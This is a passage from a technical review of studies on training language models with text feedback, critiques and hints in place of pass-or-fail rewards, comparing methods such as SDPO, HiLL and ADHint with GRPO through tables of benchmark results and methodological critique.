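| None | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| SDPO, from software responses | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO, from rewards | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| SELF, from software responses | 43.2 | 35.7 |

SELF, the paper's own method, combines self-distillation with training the model to predict the software's response to each action. It outperformed GRPO without using the pass-or-fail verdicts that GRPO received for every attempt. A model can therefore learn more from text than from verdicts, even on new tasks, if it has to learn what its actions lead to.

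Neither self-distillation nor the prediction objective was enough alone. On τ-bench, a smaller, 4-billion-weight model solved 27.2 per cent of tasks before training and 38.7 per cent after training with the full method. With self-distillation alone, it solved 29.4 per cent. With the prediction objective alone, it fell to 20.1 per cent, perhaps because it was learning to describe the software at the expense of learning to use it.

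These responses include more than reasons for failure. They also describe the results of successful actions, and they arrive after every step, so SELF's advantage may depend on information that a final error report would lack.

In one version of SDPO tested in the same experiments, the self-teacher also received the correct outcome and a label for success or failure. This lowered the τ-bench score from 36.8 to 30.6 per cent, below the untrained model's, and the smaller model showed a similar drop. The paper doesn't establish why, but giving the self-teacher more information doesn't necessarily help the student.

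### How much depends on the reader and the critic

A model can learn from a reason only if it understands that reason. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 models of different sizes, SDPO was slightly better than GRPO on the smallest models and far better on the largest, which had 8 billion weights. With an older family, Qwen2.5, SDPO did better than GRPO on the 7-billion-weight model but worse on the 1.5-billion-weight one. If the trend continues, reasons will help larger models even more, but none of the studies here trained a model as large as a leading commercial system.

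The quality of the reason matters as well, particularly when another model has to write it. Li and colleagues trained two models on about 4,000 mathematics problems with MulFeRL, their method of retrying all-fail groups after a critique. With GPT-4o as the critic, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.2 per cent on eight mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 39.6 per cent after GRPO. Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent. They then replaced the critic while keeping Qwen3-4B as the learner:

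| Source of the critiques | AMC 2023 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Minerva (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 78.6 | 59.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.0 | 58.8 | 48.8 |
| The untrained learner | 88.4 | 63.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 68.1 | 56.0 |

The learner benefited from critiques written by a copy of itself, so the method doesn't just pass on a stronger model's knowledge. But with critiques from the weakest model, the learner did slightly worse than it did with GRPO on two of the three benchmarks. A program that runs tests doesn't have this problem, because it reports what happened when the tests ran.

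MulFeRL does not isolate the effect of the reason, because its critiques also contain hints. It also makes up to 16 extra attempts at a problem, while GRPO makes none, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

Song and colleagues report much larger gains with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the learner and the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. The table compares GRPO with their two methods. The scores are for first attempts, with no critique available:

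| Task | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | Learning from retries (%) | Predicting critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

The first three tasks are logic and search puzzles, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the puzzles, models trained with GRPO sometimes developed a bad habit, such as declaring every problem impossible, and a critique could correct this. The gains on mathematics were smaller, which Song and colleagues attribute to a greater difference between training and test problems. On AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 harder problems, neither method beat GRPO by more than three percentage points, or about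 one problem.

The puzzle results also depend heavily on the training method. Applying GRPO to both the first attempt and the retry did little for first-attempt accuracy on most tasks, but raised it to 95.0 per cent on Binary Matrix.

### When the message is only "incorrect"

A model might improve in these experiments just because it learned to reconsider its answer. If so, telling it to try again would work as well as telling it what went wrong. Song and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the critique with "Your previous answer was incorrect" (or "correct" when it was). They still gave the model a second attempt and kept the training method the same.

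This comparison used Knights and Knaves and MATH500. When the model learned from its retries, full critiques led to higher accuracy than the bare verdict on both tasks, for first and second attempts alike, so the second attempt alone did not produce the full gain. When GRPO was applied to both attempts instead, first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves was about the same with either kind of feedback.

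This comparison is better evidence than those with ordinary GRPO that text feedback teaches more than pass or fail alone, because both versions had a retry. It is weaker evidence for giving reasons rather than hints, because the critic could suggest a correction as well as identify the mistake, and it was a far stronger model than the learner. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if the critique only identified the mistake.

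## Is it the content of the reason that helps, or only the second attempt?

Song and colleagues found that their model learned more from full critiques than from the word "incorrect", with a second attempt allowed in both cases. Two other explanations for a gain from feedback remain. The model may respond to anything that looks like feedback, perhaps by checking its work more carefully, even if the message doesn't apply. Or it may do just as well by trying again, because a model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a one-in-ten chance on its next try even without feedback.

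Each explanation needs its own control. To test whether the content of the reason helps, an experimenter can shuffle the feedback so that the model reads a message written about a different failed attempt, which has the usual format and length but useless content. To test whether a second attempt is enough, the experimenter can give the model the original task again, without the failed attempt or any message, and let it write as much as before.

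The fresh attempt is also the fair comparison in terms of computation, because a trainer who skips feedback can use the same computation to sample larger groups of attempts. Li and colleagues' method uses extra attempts, so the natural baseline for it is GRPO with 24 attempts per problem.

### Six ways to try again

Yao ran both controls on Countdown with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. For each of 800 failed attempts, the model retried the problem once under each of six conditions. The prompt included the failed attempt in every condition except the fresh attempt.

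| What the model read | Repaired, of 800 | Repaired (%) | New errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is incorrect. Try again." | 34 | 4.25 | 3.4 |
| The class of error | 23 | 2.88 | 3.1 |
| The specific reason, such as the value reached and the target | 38 | 4.75 | 3.3 |
| A longer message with the difference and an instruction to search | 20 | 2.50 | 8.9 |
| A specific reason from a different failure | 30 | 3.75 | 5.5 |
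| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 55 | 6.88 | 23.9 |

The specific reason produced only eight more repairs than a reason that belonged to a different failure, a difference of about one standard error that chance could easily explain. Fresh attempts did best, and they did best again when Yao repeated the experiment twice on a smaller scale, with 250 failures each time. Over all three runs, fresh attempts solved 100 of 1,300 puzzles, while attempts given the specific reason solved 56, too large a gap to put down to luck.

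Unlike the others, the fresh attempt leaves both the message and the failed attempt out of the prompt. "Try again" contains almost no information, yet it also did worse than a fresh attempt. This suggests that including the failed attempt hurt performance more than the wording of the message did. Yao didn't test giving the reason without the failed attempt, which would have settled this.

The last column of the table suggests the same thing. It appears to count second attempts that failed in a different way from the first. About a quarter of the fresh attempts failed differently, but only about 3 per cent of the attempts that followed "try again" or the specific reason did. The categories are broad, though. About 98 per cent of the original failures were valid expressions with the wrong value, so a model could write a completely different expression and still make the same kind of error.

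### What remained after training

Yao then trained separate copies of the model on the successful second attempts from four of the conditions, without the feedback in the prompt. Yao also trained two copies with reinforcement learning, one with a binary reward and one with partial credit. The table gives pass@1, the probability of solving a puzzle in one attempt, and pass@8, the probability of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

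| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the preliminary training | 8.6 | 40.8 |
| Successful fresh attempts | 16.8 | 40.6 |
| Repairs after a reason from a different failure | 12.0 | 37.0 |
| Repairs after the longer message | 11.6 | 41.4 |
| Repairs after the specific reason | 10.8 | 40.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 8.8 | 43.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 12.0 | 40.6 |

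Fresh attempts nearly doubled pass@1, although the only feedback was a verdict on which attempts to keep. The three sets of repairs differed by the equivalent of six puzzles in 500, and the mismatched reasons did slightly better than the correct ones.

I would not put much weight on the size of the gain, however.

The failed attempts appear to come from the same 500 puzzles that Yao used for the final test, so the model may have memorized some solutions. In the main run, the fresh attempts produced 55 successes, compared with 20 to 38 for each of the three sets of repairs, so they gave the model the most solutions to memorize.

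The reinforcement learning runs used separate training puzzles and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Partial credit raised pass@1 but not pass@8, while the binary reward did the reverse. In both runs, many groups gave no learning signal. That would be expected even with partial credit if it was given for valid expressions, because nearly all the failures were valid and would have earned the same score.

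These results all come from one tiny model, one type of puzzle and a few dozen successful repairs. So Yao claims only that a gain from text feedback means little until someone has compared it with a fresh attempt, not that the feedback is useless.

### Copying the failed attempt

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) offers an explanation for why the failed attempt does harm. Gumaan tested six models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, as agents that call software tools. For each task, Gumaan took a fixed wrong call and computed the model's probability of writing it, before any attempt and again after the transcript showed the call and its error message.

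The probability of repeating the failed call rose in all six models, on at least 90 per cent of the test items for each, though it should fall if the message works as intended. It rose by an average factor of about 2.8 per token. When Gumaan restricted the choice to four candidate calls, the probability went from 6 to 54 per cent.

A transcript of a failure contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The change in the call's log-probability then splits into two parts:

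total change = effect of showing the call + effect of saying that it failed

The first part was 9.9 and the second 4.0, in natural-log units, for an instruction-tuned version of Yao's model. Overall, showing the call accounted for 83 per cent of the increase. The error message made the problem slightly worse on tool calls, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the argument. When three of the models repaired Python programs, the error output pushed them away from the faulty program, but the program's own text had a far larger opposite effect.

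Language models have components that find an earlier match for the current text and predict whatever followed it. Once the model has written the first few tokens of the failed call, the copy in the transcript makes the rest of that call more probable. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also becomes more probable, but by much less.

Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure, such as a note that an argument was badly formatted, cut the increase in repetition by 76 per cent. But a note that said only that the attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the diagnosis. Longer error messages with a corrective hint also made no measurable difference. These figures measure only repetition, so a diagnosis could still help the model find the right call.

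Gumaan also let the half-billion-weight model act freely on 24 tasks:

| What the transcript kept after a failure | Failures that repeated an earlier one (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 31 | 42 |
| Both, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24 | 58 |
| A description in place of the call | 16 | 33 |
| Nothing | 80 | 33 |

The description roughly halved repetition but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. The instruction not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition, but it increased the number of tasks solved, for reasons Gumaan couldn't identify.

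Gumaan's agent repeated itself most when the failure was deleted. This seems to contradict Yao's result for fresh attempts, but the two chose tokens differently. Gumaan's agent always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt produced the same call. Yao's model chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so its fresh attempts varied. Reinforcement learning also samples at random, so Yao's setup is the better guide to training.

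### Summaries and full records

A stated reason summarizes a failure and may leave out the detail the learner needs. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with a much stronger model in *Meta-Harness*. They were improving a harness, the program that builds a language model's prompts and manages its memory. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 studied earlier versions of the harness and wrote new ones, while the weights of the model inside it stayed fixed.

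The task was text classification, and the agent always saw the earlier programs' scores and code. In one version it also read summaries written by a language model, and in another it read full traces, which record the prompts, outputs and tool calls of each run. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, a later system built on the same idea, report a similar comparison:

| What the agent read | Lee and colleagues, median program (%) | Lee and colleagues, best program (%) | Mukherjee and Tanjim, best program (%) |
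|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 |

The agent had many tries in every version, so the gap in results between traces and scores must come mostly from what it read. Summaries barely raised the median result and lowered the best one. Mukherjee and Tanjim suggest that a summary doesn't show which of several model calls caused a failure. The agent can work out the reason itself from a trace.

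The two sets of figures are so close that they may not be independent evidence. In a broader comparison by Mukherjee and Tanjim, across seven kinds of task, average accuracy was 53.9 per cent whether the feedback was traces or a single number. Neither system changes any weights, so these results concern a model's ability to diagnose failures, which is only part of learning from them.

### Removing one field at a time

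Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs*, did change the weights. Their method, FIRE, is a form of self-distillation in which the feedback on a failed attempt has four fields: the checker's result, a record of how the parser read the answer, the source of the verdict, and notes on the format. FIRE computes the self-teacher's predictions with all four fields and then again with each field missing. The influence of field j is

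‖g − g₋ⱼ‖²

where g is the training signal from the full feedback and g₋ⱼ is the signal without that field. This measures how strongly a field pulls on the student, but not whether it pulls in a useful direction. FIRE reduces the weight of influential fields only when the full signal exceeds a size limit, and it also shrinks any signal that is still too large.

The paper does not report accuracy for each field on its own. The closest test removed the most influential field. With a 1.5-billion-weight model on three mathematics datasets, average accuracy was 63.8 per cent for full FIRE and 59.3 per cent without that field. With a 3-billion-weight model on three other datasets, the figures were 73.0 and 72.4 per cent.

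The same variant also dropped the final size limit, so the loss may not show that the field's content was valuable. Another variant dropped the limit but kept the field at reduced weight, and it scored almost the same, at 59.0 and 72.3 per cent, so the missing limit probably explains most of the loss. A variant that kept the limit and gave every field its full weight averaged 61.9 and 72.2 per cent, so reducing the weight of dominant fields may help a little. Results on some datasets varied between runs by more than these differences.

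One of FIRE's baselines trains the model on its own sampled answers without any feedback text, which is roughly equivalent to Yao's fresh attempts. It averaged 59.3 per cent with the smaller model and 70.5 per cent with the larger one. Ordinary self-distillation with all four fields averaged 60.7 and 71.1 per cent. The feedback text added about a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs.

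### Do larger models escape these failures?

The copying problem seems to shrink as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, the increase in the failed call's log-probability fell from 23.9 at 135 million weights to 13.9 at 1.7 billion. But the larger models were no better at using the error message. A line fitted to all six of Gumaan's models reaches zero at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan gives the estimate mainly to warn against relying on it.

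Hübotter and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter self-teacher still copied failed attempts it was shown. Keeping feedback in the prompt worked less well than sampling again, both in their single-problem runs and in Yao's study.

But SDPO, which used the messages to update the weights, did better than repeated sampling, and its advantage over GRPO tended to grow with model size. Larger models therefore probably do benefit from the content of the messages, particularly when training doesn't depend on a retry with the failed attempt in context. A larger model doesn't make up for an uninformative message, though, since even Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from summaries.

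Neither Hübotter and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report training on shuffled messages. This would be easy to test with SDPO, because the error messages already exist and the trainer would only have to pair each one with a different attempt. If the model still beat repeated sampling, the content of the messages could not explain the advantage.

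## Do hints given during training still help once they are removed?

If feedback gives only the reason for failure, the model must find the solution itself, and on a hard task it may never do so. A hint makes success more likely. Under GRPO, a model learns from differences between attempts in a group, so it learns nothing when they all fail. For example, if a model solves a Countdown puzzle 1 per cent of the time, about 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. If the hint "Multiply the two largest numbers" raises the success rate to 30 per cent, about 94 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures.

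Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for a success rate p and a group of G attempts:

s(p; G) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

This is the probability that the attempts neither all succeed nor all fail. It is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 1, so a hint can also reveal too much.

### Learning to depend on the hint

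Training with hints, like training on retries after written feedback, improves the answers a model gives when the prompt contains help, but that help will be absent when the model is used. The improvement may carry over because the same weights produce hinted and unhinted answers, but the training objective does not require it to.

*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe case in which a model trained with hints got better at finishing solutions that a stronger model had started, but worse at solving problems alone. Each hint was the opening part of the stronger model's reasoning. When each group of attempts included both hinted and unhinted ones, the average reward of the hinted attempts rose steadily while that of the unhinted attempts collapsed.

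Mixing hinted and unhinted attempts in one group caused part of the problem. Suppose a group has four unhinted attempts with one success and four hinted attempts with three. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure gets −1. GRPO therefore reinforces mostly hinted attempts and discourages mostly unhinted ones. The trainer in these experiments also trained the model on the hint's tokens, which added direct imitation of the stronger model.

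ADHint corrects the imbalance by comparing r̄, the average reward of the whole group, with r̄ₖ, the average for attempts of the same kind (hinted or unhinted). It multiplies the advantage of a success by r̄/r̄ₖ and that of a failure by r̄ₖ/r̄. In the example, an unhinted success now has an advantage of +2 and a hinted one +0.67, while an unhinted failure has −0.5 and a hinted one −1.5. But on a task the model never solves without a hint, r̄ₖ is 0 for the unhinted attempts, so their failures get no weight and the whole update comes from hinted attempts.

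### Fading the hint or fitting it to the task

One remedy is to shorten the hints as training proceeds. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for a large model that handles text, images and audio. The trainer reveals a fraction of a worked solution's reasoning, and the fraction shrinks according to

p_hint = p_initial · exp(−γ · t · pass_initial)

where t is the training step, γ sets the speed of fading, and pass_initial is the model's pass@k on the task before reinforcement learning. With illustrative values of 0.5 for p_initial and 0.01 for γ, a task with an initial pass@k of 0.5 starts with half of the reasoning revealed. After 100 steps the trainer reveals 30 per cent, and after 500 steps 4 per cent.

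If a task's pass_initial is zero, however, the exponent is always zero and the hint never fades. The model therefore remains dependent on hints throughout training for the tasks that most need them. The schedule also doesn't adjust to the model's progress, because pass_initial is fixed at the start. The report's account of the method includes no comparison with unhinted training, so it is hard to tell how much these problems matter.

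ADHint instead sets the length of the hint from the model's current results. The trainer first samples unhinted attempts and then reveals a fraction

w = w_max · (1 − average unhinted reward)

plus a little random noise. With w_max at 0.2, the value that worked best on visual reasoning, the model sees a fifth of the reasoning if all its unhinted attempts fail and a tenth if half succeed. The hint therefore shrinks only when the model improves. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues replaced this rule with a schedule based on time, training became unstable late on, as the hints grew shorter. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 58.6 to 57.6 per cent, so the rule is worth about a point.

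Their comparison with other hint methods is less encouraging for hints in general. The table gives average accuracy on the same benchmarks for two models that read text and images, when tested without hints.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no hints | 56.5 | 61.3 |
| StepHint | 25.6 | 29.1 |
| HintGRPO | 43.7 | 54.4 |
| GHPO | 51.8 | 46.5 |
| ADHint | 58.6 | 66.4 |

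Three of the four hint methods did worse than training without hints, some of them far worse. Zhang, Tan and colleagues ran these competing methods themselves, and when training crashed, they used the last copy of the model saved before the crash. Their worked solutions were about 3,100 tokens long, while these methods usually train on solutions of a few hundred. The results show that hints can do serious harm, but not that they usually do. ADHint's lead over GRPO is also hard to attribute to hints alone, since the model learned directly from the stronger model's text.

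### Removing the hint before the update

The trainer can also show the hint while the model writes its attempt and then remove it when calculating the update. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that can write code to crop, enlarge or measure an image. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves the problem and turns its solution into a list of steps without the answer. The model makes eight more attempts with these steps in the prompt. The trainer then raises or lowers the model's probability of writing each attempt when the prompt contains only the original problem.

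This resembles the way Song and colleagues trained on successful retries, but they dropped the correction for text that the model wrote with extra help. Beacon keeps a correction for each token:

ratio = π_new(token | task, earlier text) / π_old(token | task, hint, earlier text)

The update for each token is proportional to this ratio. Because the ratio applies to one token at a time, it doesn't shrink towards zero over a long attempt, as a product of the ratios would. But if a crucial token has a probability of 0.5 with the hint and 0.05 without it, the ratio is initially 0.1, and the model learns that token at a tenth of the normal strength. The correction reduces the update least for tokens the model would have written anyway and most for tokens it needed the hint to find.

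Adding the hint procedure to GRPO raised average accuracy on 13 visual benchmarks from 57.1 to 57.6 per cent. When training also included a reward that discouraged unnecessary use of code, hints raised it from 57.8 to 59.0 per cent. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the stronger model's advice and the additional attempts. The ablation doesn't show whether removing the hint helps, because it has no version that leaves the hint in the prompt during the update.

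### Rewarding hints the model could do without

Xia and colleagues keep the hint in the prompt during the update but try to choose hints whose benefits will last after the hints are removed. Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints. When every attempt in a group fails, the hint writer reads the task, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and produces four hints. The first model makes eight attempts with each valid hint, and GRPO then uses the attempts made with the best hint.

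The choice depends on how strongly the successful attempts rely on the hint:

reliance = [log π(attempt | task, hint) − log π(attempt | task)] / number of tokens

HiLL averages this over the successful attempts. If they are about as probable without the hint, reliance is near zero. The hint writer's reward is

R = s(p; 8) · exp(−max(reliance, 0) / 0.3)

where p is the success rate with the hint. The first factor rewards hints that produce a mixture of successes and failures. The second, the transfer weight, favours hints whose successes remain likely without them.

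Suppose an algebra problem contains the expression x² − 5x + 6. One hint suggests factoring it, and the other gives the factors, (x − 2)(x − 3). With illustrative numbers:

| Hint | Successes in 8 | s(p; 8) | Reliance | Transfer weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try factoring" | 1 | 0.656 | 0.03 | 0.905 | 0.594 |
| Gives the factors | 4 | 0.992 | 0.30 | 0.368 | 0.365 |

The second hint produces more correct answers, but the first earns more reward because the model could more plausibly have written that hint's one correct answer without help. The transfer weight had a similar effect on actual hints. For one geometry problem, the hint writer trained with the transfer weight suggested in 18 words that the model introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The hint writer trained without it wrote 108 words that set up the coordinates and equations. The model solved the problem in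 13 per cent of attempts with the shorter hint and 38 per cent with the longer one.

Even the wording around a hint affected how much the model relied on it. When the hint was introduced with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you", the model wrote "Given the hint" in its answers, a phrase it is unlikely to write when there is no hint. Xia and colleagues therefore append the hint without an introduction.

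The table compares average accuracy without hints on six mathematics benchmarks and two broader sets of questions, GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, broader (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, broader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
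| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

HiLL beat GRPO by 2.7 and 3.1 points on mathematics, and the transfer weight accounted for 0.9 and 1.5 of those points. The gains on the broader questions suggest that the model learned more than how to solve the hinted problems. Scaf-GRPO, which takes its hints from an external teacher, scored slightly below GRPO on mathematics, at 21.5 and 41.0 per cent.

HiLL also used much more computation. Each training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step with the Llama model and 2.6 times as long with the Qwen model, but both methods ran for the same number of steps. Some of the gain over GRPO might therefore disappear if GRPO used larger groups and trained for the same amount of time as HiLL. Comparing HiLL with and without the transfer weight is fairer because both versions generate hints and make extra attempts.

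Xia and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for penalizing reliance:

p_without ≥ p_with · exp(−ρ)

Here p_without and p_with are the success rates without and with the hint, and ρ is the average reliance before dividing by length. Both success rates are for the same model at the same moment, so the inequality shows that a model with low reliance can already solve the task sometimes without the hint. It doesn't prove that training on hinted attempts will make unhinted success more likely. The guarantee is also weak for long answers. At a reliance of 0.03 per token, a 200-token answer has a ρ of 6, and a hinted success rate of 12.5 per cent guarantees an unhinted rate of only about 0.03 per cent.

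### How far the learning carries

Benchmark averages don't show what a model learned from a particular problem. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, therefore trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems and tested it at five distances from them:

| Distance | Test problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The training problem itself, in Python | Crossing a maze in which cells turn to lava and back |
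| D1 | The same problem, in C++ | The same maze |
| D2 | The same task with a different story | A railway on which track segments close and reopen |
| D3 | A different problem from the same family of algorithms | Finding the fewest buses needed between two cities |
| D4 | A problem chosen without regard to the training problem | A question about paths in a tree with an added edge |

The study compared three versions of GRPO, all with a binary reward. The first used no hints, the second added pseudocode (an outline of the program in informal code) to the training problems, and the third named each problem's key idea.

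The main comparison uses checkpoints at which each version solved about 60 per cent of its attempts at the training problems. A model that has mastered more of the training problems will usually do better on their variants too. If one version simply learned faster, a comparison at the end of training would mix how much it had learned with how far that learning carried. Comparing at equal mastery isolates the second. The appendix gives these scores, shown here as percentages:

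| Training | Step | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| No hints | 170 | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Pseudocode | 70 | 60 | 57 | 38 | 23 | 27 |
| Key idea | 60 | 60 | 56 | 35 | 22 | 29 |

With hints, the model reached 60 per cent in well under half the steps it needed without them. The hinted version did about as well as the unhinted one when the same problem appeared in another language or with a new story. On different problems from the same family, it did no better than before training, while the unhinted version gained 9 points. On unrelated problems, the hinted versions improved by 5 and 7 points and the unhinted version by 13.

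Each score covers only 64 problems, so a 10-point gap is about six problems. Both kinds of hint produced the pattern, which makes it more convincing. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that hints make successful attempts easier to find but tie the learning to the particular problem. Results from self-distillation, using a teacher that saw worked solutions, support this explanation. That method also reached about 60 per cent on the training problems, but scored only 13 per cent at D3 and 16 per cent at D4, well below the untrained model.

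### Equal mastery or equal training

The matched comparison gives the unhinted model 100 or more extra steps of practice. A developer with a fixed amount of computation might care more about results after the same number of steps, and the appendix allows a rough comparison:

| Training | Step | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 60 | 41 | 34 | 32 | 24 | 29 |
| Key idea | 60 | 60 | 56 | 35 | 22 | 29 |
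| No hints | 120 | 51 | 46 | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| Key idea | 110 | 70 | 63 | 42 | 21 | 30 |

At step 60, the hinted model was far ahead of the unhinted one on the training problems and their C++ versions, and about level with it on different problems. After 110 to 120 steps, the two were still level on unrelated problems, so the matched comparison's gap on those problems may reflect the unhinted model's longer training. But at D3 the unhinted model had improved to 33 per cent, while the hinted one was at 21 per cent. Extra practice doesn't explain that gap, which is the experiment's best evidence that hints made the learning narrower.

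This seems to conflict with HiLL's gains on broader questions, but the training was quite different. HiLL trained on 15,000 problems about four times each, whereas Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 64. HiLL also gave hints only after a whole group of attempts had failed, and it penalized reliance on them. As described, the two hinted versions in the Spectrum experiment had no such penalty and neither faded the hint nor removed it before the update. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against simple hints than against hints chosen for transfer.

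### Problems the model never solves alone

The Spectrum experiment also provides little evidence about the case where hints seem most necessary, when the model fails every attempt at a problem without them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues chose training problems that the untrained model had solved at least once in eight attempts. GRPO without hints therefore had successes to learn from, and hints only made them more frequent.

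They ran a separate test on problems that the model had failed in all of 32 attempts, but it compared reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions and included no hints. The model rarely earned rewards at first, but it eventually learned from the occasional solutions it found. Failing 32 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 32 about 72 per cent of the time.

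HiLL and Beacon concentrate their hints on harder problems, but eight failed attempts are even weaker evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will fail all eight in about 66 per cent of cases. Their average gains therefore cover both problems that the model could sometimes solve and problems that it could not, and do not show how much hints helped with each. None of these comparisons includes a version that received only the reason for failure. That feedback might also have helped on the hardest problems, as error output did in SDPO's single-problem runs.

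If the success rate on a problem without hints really is zero, models trained with and without hints cannot be compared at equal mastery, because the model trained without them never reaches the required level. A hint would still be an improvement even if it taught the model to solve only that problem and its close variants.

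## Does showing the right answer teach more than showing what went wrong?

A full reference solution is the largest hint a trainer can give. In self-distillation, only the self-teacher sees the solution. The trainer could instead give the self-teacher a critique of the student's attempt. Both are privileged information, meaning information that is available during training but not when the model is used.

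Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared showing a model the right answer with showing it a critique of its own attempt, keeping the model, the loss and the other settings the same. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems, each of which it had solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts. A frozen model with 32 billion weights wrote the critiques, going through each attempt step by step. They also trained a copy of Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. Each trained model then answered each of 30 test problems 12 times.

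| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Most common answer correct (%) | At least one of 12 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Self-distillation, critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

The critique came first on every measure, but the test had very few problems. Its lead of 5.27 points in average accuracy equals about one and a half problems, and its lead in the last column is exactly one problem. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems themselves to pick the best checkpoint separately for each measure, which inflates the scores of all three methods. By the end of training, self-distillation's lead over GRPO in average accuracy was only about 8 points. The order of the three methods is plausible, but the sizes of the gaps are not reliable.

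### Why a correct solution can penalize correct steps

A reference solution usually differs from the student's attempt in method or wording. The self-teacher then assigns higher probabilities to the solution's wording and lower probabilities to the student's tokens, even where the student was right.

Suppose the student answers the Countdown puzzle with 5 × (8 − 2), and the reference solution is 2 + 8 × 5. A critique keeps the student's "5 ×" and continues with "8 + 2". The table gives illustrative probabilities for two of the student's tokens, with SDPO's advantages in brackets.

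| Token | Student | Self-teacher with the solution | Self-teacher with the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5", a good start | 0.30 | 0.05 (−1.8) | 0.90 (+1.1) |
| "(", the mistake | 0.50 | 0.10 (−1.6) | 0.02 (−3.2) |

With the solution, the good start gets slightly more blame than the mistake, only because the solution happens to begin with a 2. With the critique, the good start becomes more probable and nearly all the blame falls on the bracket. (Kara and Ersoy trained with a different form of the loss, which changes the size of these pushes but not their direction.)

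The paper's plots of real attempts show the same pattern. In one fully correct attempt, the reference solution produced negative advantages almost throughout, while the critique produced positive ones. In an attempt with one wrong step, the critique's negative advantages clustered just after the error. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't measure how often the pattern occurs.

The critique works this way because the critic copies the student's correct steps word for word. Gumaan's models repeated failed tool calls because they tended to copy, and the same tendency is useful here if the critic leaves out the wrong step. When the critic quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the self-teacher copied the mistake, and the advantages were overwhelmingly positive.

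Feedback also worked badly when the critic said a step was correct without copying the student's wording. Because the feedback didn't contain that wording, the self-teacher shifted towards other phrasings, and the advantages were negative across a fully correct attempt, much as they were with the reference solution. The evidence on both of these rejected formats again comes from plots, not accuracy scores.

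### The critique also contained the answer

The winning critique gave much more than a reason for failure. When an attempt was wrong, the critic named the error in one phrase, corrected the step, and finished the solution, including the final answer. So the experiment compared two ways of showing the right answer, one of them tailored to the student's attempt. It is good evidence for tailoring feedback to the attempt, but it doesn't show that a model learns more when the answer is withheld.

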